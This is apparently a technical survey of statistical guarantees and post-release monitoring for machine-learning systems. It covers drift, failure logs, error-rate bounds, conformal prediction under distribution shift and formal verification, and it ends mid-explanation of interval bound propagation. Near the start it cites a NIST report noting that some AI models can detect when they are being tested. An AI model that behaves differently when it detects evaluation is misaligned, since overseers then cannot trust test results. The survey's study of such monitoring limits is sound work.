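# Guarantees before release and monitoring after release for machine-learning systems

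## What can go wrong after release and when each check acts

A machine-learning system is a computer program whose behaviour comes largely from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Its developers fit a model to past cases, test it on further cases, and release it. A hospital might connect it to patient records, a bank to a stream of payments, or an aircraft maker to a camera. After release, the model works on cases its developers never had, and it can fail in ways their tests did not show.

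Engineers guard against such failures both before and after release. Before release, they can try to establish a guarantee, which is a statement backed by a proof or a statistical bound that, under stated assumptions, a specific failure cannot happen or stays below a stated rate. After release, they can monitor the system's inputs, outputs, outcomes and infrastructure to detect change or failure. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of monitoring methods, distinguishes testing, which happens at discrete moments under controlled conditions, from monitoring, which runs continuously on live data.

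*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, gives several reasons why tests before release are not enough on their own. Controlled tests leave out much of what happens in real use, AI systems often respond differently to the same input on different occasions, and some models can detect that they are being tested. But monitoring is far from routine. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

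### From training data to live use

A Danish model for chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a blood cancer, shows the usual path to release. *Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model* (Agius, Riis-Jensen and colleagues, 2024) describes how it uses 84 variables from a patient's records to predict whether the patient will have a serious infection or need treatment within two years. The developers built it on the records of 4,149 patients and kept some of them out of the training data for testing, because a model can do very well on its training cases and badly on new ones. Of the held-out patients whom the model marked as high-risk, 72% went on to have a serious infection or need treatment, and the model had marked 75% of all the held-out patients who did. To release the model, the developers connected it to the record system of two hospitals, which sends it new data every night.

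Some hospitals run a silent trial between the test and full use. The model makes predictions for current patients, but clinicians do not see the predictions until the team is satisfied with the results. According to *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, the length of the trial depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts.

A case's label is the correct answer used to score the model's prediction. For the leukaemia model, the label is whether the patient had an infection or treatment within the two years. The label delay is the time between a prediction and the arrival of its label, which is two years for this model. A model that predicts whether a taxi rider will leave a tip gets its label at the end of the ride. The delay for payment-fraud models is between these two, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports that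 observation windows of 120 days or more are common.

A system's operating domain is the set of conditions in which its designers intend it to work and to which its guarantees apply. For a camera-based landing aid, the domain might be daylight approaches to a listed set of runways. The idea comes from automated driving. The European aviation regulator EASA has adapted it for machine learning, and its examples include limits on environment, geography and time of day. Outside its domain, a system may perform worse without creating a safety problem, as *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out. The idea has caught on slowly outside transport, and most audits of algorithms examine a system's general properties without defining an operating domain, according to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026).

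### Covariate shift and concept drift

Two things can change in a body of cases: P(X), how often each kind of input X occurs, and P(Y|X), how likely each answer Y is to be correct for a given input X.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose a hospital's model is wrong for 5% of patients under 65 and 15% of older patients. With equal numbers in each group, it is wrong 10% of the time. If older patients come to make up 80% of admissions, the error rate rises to 13%, even though no individual patient's risk has changed. If the model were equally accurate in both age groups, the same shift would not change the error rate. A harmful shift is a change in the data that raises the error rate by more than a stated tolerance. The rise here is three percentage points, so the shift is harmful if the hospital's tolerance is two points but not if it is five.

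Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of an outcome given the inputs. *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021) gives the example of a recession in which taxi riders take the same trips but tip less. Concept drift also occurs when surgeons adopt a technique with fewer complications, so that a model trained on older operations overstates the risk for similar patients.

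Papers define these terms differently, so each paper's definitions are worth checking. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of case studies, uses "concept drift" for any change in inputs and answers taken together, while Dolin and colleagues use it only when the inputs stay the same. In practice, the inputs and their relation to the answers usually change together. *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers* describes how the coronavirus pandemic brought new diagnosis codes into medical records, which changed both the frequency of the codes and the relations between them and worsened the performance of models trained on the older codes.

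The distinction still matters for monitoring, because a shift in inputs can be detected from the inputs themselves. Pure concept drift leaves the input distribution unchanged, so detecting it requires labels or a proxy for them.

### Causes of failure

When a model's performance declines after release, the cause most people think of is a changed population. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* mentions in passing that staff had to switch off a widely used sepsis-alert system during the pandemic because it could not cope with the change in patients. It is unclear how common such decline is. Vela and colleagues found that performance fell over time in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, and people often cite this figure as if it were a failure rate for deployed products. *High Time for Pathology AI* rejects that reading for pathology and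 treats decline as a risk, not a certainty.

The relation between input and answer can change for outside reasons, such as a new insurance policy that sends more patients back to hospital, or because of the model itself. If nurses give extra care to patients whom a model flags as likely to return, fewer of them return, and the records then understate how likely those patients are to return without that care.

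Many failures in practice are ordinary IT problems. At the Mayo Clinic, a model called Control Tower estimates which inpatients need palliative care, using 126 inputs and running about 80,000 times a day. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) lists 14 errors logged from August 2019 to May 2023. They include a server reboot that the team had not been told about, a security certificate update, timeouts, and a restructured table of diagnosis codes that broke a query. Only one entry concerns a shift in the data. The model's count of troponin blood tests was gradually falling because the laboratory had adopted a new code for the test that the model's data feed did not recognise.

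The log is a convenience sample drawn from emails between IT staff and data scientists. The team had no labels to monitor, so a slow loss of accuracy would probably not have shown up in the log. But Papasian and Underwood, in *How ML Breaks*, found something similar in a very different setting when they classified years of outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines. Most of the outages had more to do with running software across many machines than with machine learning.

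According to *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026), pipeline faults are also hard to trace because the symptom usually appears several steps downstream of the cause. Tracing them therefore requires observability, which means recording enough about a running system to find out both that it misbehaved and why.

Updates can also cause problems. Unlike ordinary software, a machine-learning system changes with its model and data as well as its code, and an update to any of the three can harm users without producing an obvious software error. The Mayo log has two such entries: model errors after an upgrade of the records system in April 2021, and an unintended change to a data format in April 2023. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends reassessing the performance claim whenever a team retrains the model, changes a threshold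 or alters how inputs reach the model.

Finally, a model can fail after release even if nothing changes. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) calls a fault dormant until it causes an error, and a released model may have dormant faults from its first day. The leukaemia model came close to such a case. The stage of the disease, one of its key variables, was present for every patient in the research data but missing for 72.2% of those in the hospital system. Researchers had typed the values into a structured database, while the hospital mostly had them in parts of the record that the software could not read. The developers had designed the model to handle missing values and to report its confidence, which lessened the problem.

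A subtler kind of first-day fault comes from the training process. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) shows, with examples from medical imaging to language processing, that one training procedure can produce many models that have equally good held-out scores but behave very differently in use. The held-out test therefore gives no reason to prefer one over another. A monitor that compares this month's data with last month's won't find the fault either, because it is present in both months.

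### One timeline for all the checks

A failure after release can have five stages: a fault begins, errors (wrong outputs) occur, a signal becomes measurable, an alarm goes off, and someone responds. In the troponin case, the fault began when the laboratory changed its code. The signal grew as the count of recognised tests fell. An analyst checked the monitoring screen on Mondays and Thursdays, so a signal that appeared just after Thursday's check would have gone unnoticed for about four days. The response was to link the new code to the old input.

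The order of the moments can vary. A signal in the inputs can appear before any error, while a signal in the labels can appear only after an error has occurred. Detection delay is the time from the start of the failure, when errors begin, to the alarm.

| Check | When it acts | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release test | Before release, on faults already present | Labelled held-out cases | Conditions absent from the test cases |
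| Proof | Before release, for every input the proof covers | A precise statement of acceptable outputs, and a model of the system | Failures outside that statement, or after an assumption breaks |
| Limit enforced at run time | Between a bad output and its effect | A rule that a simple component can check | Wrong outputs that stay within the limit |
| Drift alarm | Once enough changed inputs have arrived, before or after errors | Live inputs and a reference sample | Concept drift that leaves inputs unchanged |
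| Performance alarm | After errors, plus the label delay | Labels | Errors whose labels have not arrived |

An alarm is useful only if there is time to act on it. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) borrows a rule from ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles. Detecting a fault and reacting to it must together take no longer than the fault tolerant time interval, which is the time from the fault to the earliest failure it could cause if nobody intervenes.

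In an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin automatically for people with diabetes, a wrong command takes time to push blood sugar to a dangerous level, so a monitor can act before harm occurs. Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, built a monitor that checks each command against the patient's current state and substitutes a corrective one if it predicts danger. In simulations with two controllers, it averted the hazard 54% of the time.

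When outcomes take a long time to arrive, monitoring inputs may provide the only early warning. Agius and colleagues set up their system to store predictions for measuring performance and inputs for anticipating shifts. Checking the inputs can reveal a missing disease stage in the first night's data, two years before the first new patient's outcome is complete.

Input alarms can fail too. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a simulated decline in which a classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 while no input monitor gave a reliable signal. A performance alarm with instant labels went off soon after the decline began. With labels a week late it went off later, and with labels a month late it did not go off during the simulation. The simulation lasted only about 33 days, so the last result follows almost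 directly from the label delay. Performance alarms in real deployments also have to wait for labels, and a later section calculates the effects of that delay.

### The logical form of the two claims

A guarantee is a conditional: if these assumptions hold, this failure does not occur, or stays below this rate. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, break it into parts that are easy to run together:

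(a property proved of the model) and (assumptions true of this deployment) ⇒ (the property holds of the deployed system)

A proof applies only to the model that the engineers analysed, meaning their mathematical description of the trained network and possibly its surroundings. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) points out, for example, that a proof that an AI agent's recorded payments stay within budget does not establish that the service charged no additional fees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) makes this dependence on a model part of its definition of a guaranteed safe system, which must have a model of the world, a safety specification (a precise statement of what is acceptable) and a verifier that checks one against the other. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) stated that formal verification offers complete certainty only "given specified assumptions",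 and judged that the methods of the time could not give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems.

The central assumption behind a statistical guarantee is usually that live data follow the same distribution as the data used in the test. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) makes this point about performance guarantees for conventional models in general. If the assumption fails, the guarantee no longer applies. The system may still work well, but the proof gives no reason to expect that it will. If a failure that the proof ruled out does occur, either an assumption was false or the proof contained a mistake.

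A monitor checks data that have already arrived for a change in distribution or a rise in errors. Dolin and colleagues treat these as separate statistical tests. The first tests the hypothesis that the data before and after release have the same distribution. The second tests the hypothesis that performance has fallen by no more than a tolerance τ, so that M(before) − M(now) ≤ τ, where M is a score such as accuracy. An alarm is evidence against the hypothesis being tested, subject to a false alarm rate, which is the probability of an alarm when no harmful shift has happened. Rejecting the first hypothesis does not mean that the second is false, because inputs can change a great deal without any loss of accuracy.

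A monitor may raise no alarm even though the data have shifted. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* warns against assuming that there is no shift between two datasets just because no difference is visible. The test may have had too few cases, or the change may be in something nobody measured.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with robots, describes monitoring after release as a check on whether the assumptions behind the release still hold. Under its approach, designers record, for every monitored condition, the assumption at stake, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the required response and its deadline, and who has authority to resolve the event. They can do this only if someone has stated the assumptions. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions, supporting 321 guarantees, from 104 papers on systems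 that combine software with physical machinery. They found that authors rarely made their assumptions about neural networks explicit and often left those about sensors and perception underspecified.

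## Bounding the error rate before release

The simplest statistical guarantee comes from counting failures on a test sample. A team defines failure, collects labelled cases from the system's operating domain, runs the model on them and counts the failures. The team then uses this count to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate in all similar cases.

### From a clean test to a bound

Assume that the model fails on each case with the same unknown probability p, and that the cases are independent. The chance of getting through n cases without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, such a clean run is unlikely, so a clean run is evidence that p is small. For a bound with 95% confidence, the team finds the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

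(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the team needs about 3/0.0001 = 30,000 failure-free cases. With 300 failure-free cases, the team can show only that the rate is below 1%.

The 95% means that a system whose true error rate is above the bound has less than a 5% chance of passing the test. The probability that a passing system's true rate is below the bound also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test, so it need not be 95%.

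A failure during the test does not rule out a guarantee, but it makes the guarantee more expensive:

| Failures seen in n cases | Upper bound on the rate (95% confidence) | Approximate cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 105,000 |

The team has to choose a row before testing starts. If it plans for 30,000 cases, sees a failure, extends the test to 47,000, and keeps extending it after each further failure, a bad system has more than a 5% chance of passing. Sequential tests, which a later section applies to live data, are designed to allow for checking the results repeatedly.

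### Failures too rare to count

The required number of cases is inversely proportional to the tolerated rate, and for some failures it is impractically large. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated this number for self-driving cars in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show that their rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

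Even that assumes no deaths occur. To estimate a death rate of this size to within 20%, a developer would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Injury rates are much easier to bound because injuries are more common. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the 3/n rule requires about 3.9 million injury-free miles.

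A fleet of 1,000 cars would cover the 275 million miles in 15 months, but if those cars are already carrying the public, the evidence comes after release. The calculation also assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes during the test. Strictly speaking, a driving-software update halfway through would restart the count. Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher quoted in Jones's mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), defends the RAND conclusion as valid for someone whose only evidence of safety is distance driven without an accident.

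Aviation has stricter targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most 10⁻⁹. Such a system runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours between failures. Testing one copy until it first failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take 114 years. Butler and Finelli also tried reliability growth models, which use the history of bugs found and fixed to predict the failure rate of the corrected program. For one program, the model predicted that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear.

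Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour still gives about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, so the target is not absurd.

Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by a Bayesian route, which starts from an assessor's prior belief and updates it with the test results. For an assessor who begins with no opinion, the chance that a system will run for another t hours, after t₀ hours without failure, is

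t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. An assessor who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only 1,000, must essentially believe before the test begins that the system is that reliable.

That belief could come from a developer's record. But if all n earlier projects succeeded, and the assessor started with no opinion about the developer's methods, the expected chance that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that is about 92%, which is far too weak to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not enough to support such a claim.

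In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at the earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing its developer can pay for. They reject the view, which people have sometimes taken from these papers, that the limit is fixed at a failure probability such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per use. Cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible, but the main doubt is then whether the simulator is faithful and whether the test oracle, the procedure that decides if an output is correct, makes mistakes.

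Butler and Finelli's figures include an exception of this kind. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they would need only about 1.3 years of testing to reach the same target. Many machine-learning systems are more like this case than like flight controls. A classifier can work through a million stored scans quickly, and the difficult part is finding the correct answer for each one. If experts mislabel one scan in a thousand, testers cannot establish an error rate of one in ten thousand without a second review of every apparent failure and some check on the apparent successes.

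According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding safety level, but also recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

### Conformal prediction

Counting errors measures the error rate of a model whose outputs are already fixed. Conformal prediction instead lets the team choose the error rate in advance. The system returns a set of possible answers, and the method makes the set large enough to contain the correct answer at the required rate. This rate, called the coverage, is one minus the chosen error rate.

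Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, set out the usual version, split conformal prediction. With 999 labelled cases and a target of 90%, it goes as follows:

1. Set aside the 999 cases, none of which the model has trained on, as a calibration set.
2. Give each case a score that is higher when the correct answer fits the model's prediction less well. One simple score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.
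3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the tolerated rate of misses. Here that is 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, so the threshold is the 900th smallest score.
4. For a new case, return every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the 900th score is 0.8, the system returns every answer that the model gives a probability of at least 20%. If the model rates a skin image as 65% likely to be a harmless mole, 25% a melanoma and 10% something else, the system returns the mole and the melanoma. When the output is a number, the score can be the size of the error, and the system returns an interval that extends by the threshold on either side of the prediction.

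The proof assumes only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 999 calibration cases and the new case is equally probable. Independent cases from a single distribution satisfy this assumption. Under exchangeability, the new case's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The set contains the correct answer whenever the score takes one of the first 900 places, which happens with probability 900/1,000, or 90%, and ties can only raise this probability.

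A poor model gets the same coverage as a good one, but its prediction sets are larger and less useful. Very small calibration sets also make the output useless. For 95% coverage with 18 calibration cases, the threshold would be the 19th smallest score, which doesn't exist, so it is set to infinity and the system returns every possible answer.

The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn, as well as over new cases. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) similarly notes that, under a related guarantee for language models, the error rate in one test can exceed the target without contradicting the theorem. With 999 calibration cases, the long-run coverage of a particular threshold will usually be between 88% and 92%, but with 60 it can easily be as low as 83%.

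*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) used a calibration set of that size for five models that predict kidney disease risk. On 61 test patients from the same source, four models exceeded the 90% target and one reached only 80%. Eniolade attributes the shortfall to that model's poor probabilities. But the guarantee does not depend on good probabilities, and much of the shortfall could be due to chance with samples this small.

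A team that wants assurance about the specific threshold it will release can subtract a margin from its target rate. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) gives a margin inversely proportional to the square root of the number of calibration cases. For 999 cases and 95% confidence, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, which reduces a 90% target to a lower bound of 85.7%. An exact calculation for continuous scores gives a higher lower bound, about 88%.

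### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control can limit errors other than leaving the correct answer out of a set. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) describes it as an extension by Angelopoulos and colleagues that limits the average of any loss, provided the loss has a maximum value and moves in only one direction as the team adjusts a setting.

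Take a system that flags possible tumours on a scan, with a loss equal to the share of a patient's tumours that it misses. The loss lies between 0 and 1, and lowering the system's flagging threshold can never increase it. The team runs the system on the calibration scans at a range of thresholds and chooses the highest one at which

(sum of calibration losses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 is the worst possible loss for the new patient. With 999 scans and a 5% limit, the losses can total at most 49. If the loss is instead 1 when a set leaves out the correct answer and 0 otherwise, a 10% limit allows 99 misses in 999 cases. This gives the 900th smallest score again, so conformal prediction is a special case of this method.

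How useful the guarantee is depends on the choice of loss. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* controls how often a language model gives a wrong answer when it may decline to answer. A 5% limit then applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the model declines. A model that answers 20% of questions and gets 25% of those wrong meets the limit exactly, so anyone judging the system also needs to know how often it answers and how accurate those answers are.

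### How a shift breaks the guarantee

Suppose that 80% of a hospital's patients belong to group A, for whom the sets contain the correct diagnosis 95% of the time, and 20% to group B, for whom they contain it 70% of the time. Average coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, so the system meets its target. If group B grows to 60% of patients, coverage falls to 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%. This pure covariate shift leaves the model, the threshold and the coverage within each group unchanged, but the new patients are no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases.

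Even before the shift, three in ten patients in group B were getting sets without the right diagnosis. One remedy is to calibrate each group separately, because if both groups have 90% coverage, so does any mixture of them. This requires the team to identify the groups in advance and collect enough labelled cases from each. The team cannot do the same for every individual patient. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues note that exact coverage for every possible input is generally impossible with finite data, unless the team makes strong assumptions or accepts trivially large sets.

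Measured losses of coverage vary widely. For a skin-lesion classifier with a 90% target, *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* reports 90.4% coverage on images from the original source and 84.2% on a second collection. *The dashboard says “perfect”* tested detectors of network attacks on traffic from a different year, and the baseline model's coverage fell from 90% to between 15% and 38%. The coverage of Eniolade's kidney models fell to between 21% and 25% on patients from a Boston hospital. This last result is weak evidence of what an ordinary change of hospital would do, because the test included only 97 patients and the Boston data lacked 7 of the model's 24 inputs, which Eniolade filled in with typical values from the training data.

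In the most systematic comparison, Lawal and colleagues tested 12 ways of producing 95% intervals on seven engineering datasets, under no shift, a mild shift and a hard shift. With no shift, the intervals from all four conformal methods contained the true value in at least 94.6% of cases on every dataset. Under the mild shift, where old and new cases still overlapped, the four methods' average coverage ranged from 89% to 95%. Under the hard shift, average coverage ranged from 48% to 75% for the three conformal methods that always gave an interval.

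One of the datasets shows why calibration did not help. The models learned to predict a building's heating load from designs with glazing ratios of at most 25%, then had to predict it for designs at 40%. A decision-tree model's output stays constant beyond the range of its training data, so it kept predicting about 22.8 kWh/m², the value it had learned for 25% glazing, while the true average was 25.4. The intervals from the two conformal methods that used such trees without reweighting contained the true load in 3% and 4% of cases. Calibration had set the width of those intervals from errors on buildings within the training range, where the model was accurate.

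### Guarantees that allow for a shift

Statisticians have several ways of extending the guarantee, and each replaces exchangeability with another assumption.

*Weighted conformal prediction*, which Lawal and colleagues credit to Tibshirani and colleagues (2019), reweights the calibration cases so that they resemble the new population. Each case's weight is how common its inputs are now divided by how common they were in calibration. In the hospital example, group B rose from 20% to 60% of patients, so each of its cases gets a weight of 3. Group A fell from 80% to 40%, so each of its cases gets a weight of 0.5. The method then calculates the threshold from the weighted scores and the new case's own weight.

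This restores the 90% average if there has been no concept drift, every kind of new case was possible in the calibration data, and the team knows the weights. In practice, the team has to estimate the weights from unlabelled new inputs. Unequal weights also reduce the effective sample size, usually calculated as (Σw)²/Σw². In the example, 1,000 calibration cases carry about as much information as 500 equally weighted ones. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that large weights may require larger calibration samples, and that capping the weights generally introduces bias.

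In the engineering benchmark, weighting worked well under mild shift. On the six datasets where it could be checked against exact weights, it raised average coverage from 91% to 95% and coverage in the worst subgroup from 83% to 92%. However, the method abstains, returning an infinite interval, when too few calibration cases resemble the new one. It did so for 76% of cases in a small dataset of yacht hulls. Better estimates of the weights would not have reduced abstention, since the exact weights led to slightly more of it overall.

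Under hard shift, the method abstained on 85% of cases on average, which is the right response for inputs outside the training range. But weighting cannot detect or correct concept drift, so its intervals can fail without any abstention. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* moved a pancreatic cancer classifier between groups of patients, and one conformal method had 84.7% coverage both with and without weighting, against a target of 95%.

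*Bounds beyond exchangeability*, from Barber and colleagues (2023), accept a loss of coverage and limit its size. The simplest version uses total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event. If the new distribution is within a distance ρ of the old one, *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* proves that coverage is at least

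1 − α − ρ

This bound covers concept drift as well as covariate shift, as long as ρ measures the change in inputs and answers together, but it is often loose. In the hospital example, group B's share has risen by 40 percentage points, so the distance is 0.4 and the bound guarantees only 50% coverage, while the true coverage is 80%. A team also cannot determine ρ from unlabelled data if the answers may have changed too. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which applies risk control to language models' calls to outside tools, describes the bound as useful only when the distance is known or tightly limited.

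*C-GRPO* (2026) calibrated a language model on school-level mathematics problems with a target coverage of 88%, then tested it on increasingly different subjects. Coverage stayed well above the theoretical minimum even on graduate-level science questions. But that minimum is low when the calibration and test distributions are far apart, so this does not show that coverage stayed near 88%.

In *robust optimisation*, the team chooses a set of possible shifts in advance and calibrates for the worst one. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) cites work by Cauchois and colleagues (2024) on sets that contain every distribution within a given distance of the training data. With total variation as the distance and ρ = 0.05, a team that wants 90% coverage can calibrate for 95%, which means using the 950th of 999 scores instead of the 900th. The prediction sets become larger for every case, whether or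 not a shift occurs. To protect against ρ = 0.10, the team would have to calibrate for 100% coverage, which makes the threshold infinite. Other measures of distance behave less abruptly, but the team still has to choose how large a set of shifts to allow for, and it cannot determine from data collected before a shift how large that shift will be.

*ReCIRC* (2026) estimates how the risk varies from input to input and sets the threshold for each input accordingly. Its guarantee holds under any covariate shift that introduces no new kinds of input, so the team does not need to know the new mixture. The team does need an accurate estimate of the risk for every kind of input, including rare ones, because the largest underestimate for any one kind determines how far the real risk can exceed the target.

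In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) calibrate on unlabelled new cases, using the model's own predictions in place of labels. They prove a minimum coverage that depends on the model's original error and on how far the inputs for each correct answer have shifted. In tests on standard image datasets, their method lost less coverage under shift, but its prediction sets were larger. As with the other bounds, someone has to supply a limit on the shift.

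New labels remove most of these difficulties. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* recalibrated on half of 2,000 images from an outside dataset and tested on the other half. Coverage was 90.2% against a target of 90%, and 94.6% against a target of 95%. To get more out of a small labelled sample, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues use part of it to train a second model that predicts where the original model is wrong, and calibrate on the rest. The coverage guarantee then holds on average for the new population, and the prediction sets tend to be larger for cases where the original model is unreliable.

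For a hospital or factory about to adopt an outside model, a few hundred to a thousand local labels are therefore more useful than any correction that avoids labels. The Epic sepsis model, discussed in a later section, is a well-known example of why such local validation is needed. The new guarantee based on these labels still stops holding if conditions change again, and where labels take two years to arrive, the calibration cases are at least two years old by the time the team can use them.

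### Where tests go wrong in practice

The bound is justified only if the test cases are a fair sample of the cases the system will meet, but they often come from whatever data the team had. Suppose that a driving system passes the 1-in-10,000 test on data in which 2% of cases are at night. It could still fail in 1 in 200 cases at night and never by day. If a fifth of real use is at night, the overall failure rate would be 1 in 1,000, ten times the bound. The team can avoid this by sampling in the proportions it expects in use, or by setting a separate bound for each important condition in the operating domain.

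Randomly dividing the available data into training and test cases makes the two parts alike, so it cannot reveal errors that arise when conditions change. Lawal and colleagues recommend also dividing the data by whatever will differ in use, such as time, temperature or site. In one of their datasets, from low-cost air sensors, one method's coverage was at least 93% on held-out hours from before December, but between 69% and 74% from December to March, the sensors' first winter.

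Leakage occurs when information about the test or calibration cases gets into training. It can be hard to notice when one patient or machine contributes many records. The benchmark includes data from jet engines, each with a long series of sensor readings. Dividing the readings at random put the same engines in both training and calibration, which made the calibration errors too small because a familiar engine is easier to predict than a new one. On unseen engines, the coverage of one conformal method fell from 96% to 90%, and from 90% to 78% in its worst subgroup, even without distribution shift. Keeping all of an engine's readings in the same set fixed the problem.

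Related records weaken the counting bound too. If 30,000 images come from 300 patients, and the model tends to get all of a patient's images right or all of them wrong, the test is closer to 300 independent cases than to 30,000. A test with no failures then supports a failure rate below about 1%, not 0.01%.

Reusing a test set has a similar effect. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a model on the same 30,000 cases, and each version has a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000. Each has a 5% chance of a clean run. If the versions fail on unrelated cases, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and the team will release that one. To bring the overall chance back to 5%, the team must limit each version's chance of passing wrongly to 0.25%, which requires about 60,000 clean cases. This correction works only if the team fixes the 20 versions in advance. If developers study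 the failures and change the model in response, the test set has become training data, and the team needs fresh cases for the final test.

Finally, a good average can hide poor performance in a subgroup, as in the hospital example. Under mild shift in the engineering benchmark, most methods covered 5 to 10 percentage points less in their worst subgroup than on average. The guarantee allows much larger gaps. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* shows that a limit of α on the overall risk permits a risk of up to α/p in a group that makes up a share p of cases. With a 5% limit, a group that makes up a tenth of cases could have a 50% error rate. A separate limit for each group prevents this but requires more data. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 in each of eight groups, a team needs 30,000 cases without a failure from each, or 240,000 in all.

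## Proving properties of a neural network

However many cases a team tests, it leaves almost all possible inputs untested. Formal verification can cover every input in a set at once, even an infinite set, because it works with the network's arithmetic instead of running examples. It needs a trained network whose weights no longer change, a set of inputs and a specification. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the usual definition. For a network Φ, an input set X and a set S of unsafe outputs, a verifier tries to show that

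for every x in X, Φ(x) is not in S

The best-studied specification is local robustness. Here, X contains every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount ε in each pixel, and S contains the outputs that would put the image in a different class. The specification does not depend on how often each input occurs, so covariate shift cannot break the guarantee as long as the new inputs are still in X.

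A verifier can return a proof, a counterexample (an input in X with an unsafe output) or no answer within its time limit. It is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time.

### Bounding a small network by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0.4 and 0.6, and two hidden units:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

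y = 1 − h1 − h2

A unit that computes ReLU(z) is active when z is positive, and it outputs z. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. Suppose the specification requires y to be at least 0.75.

The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, calculates a range for each quantity in turn:

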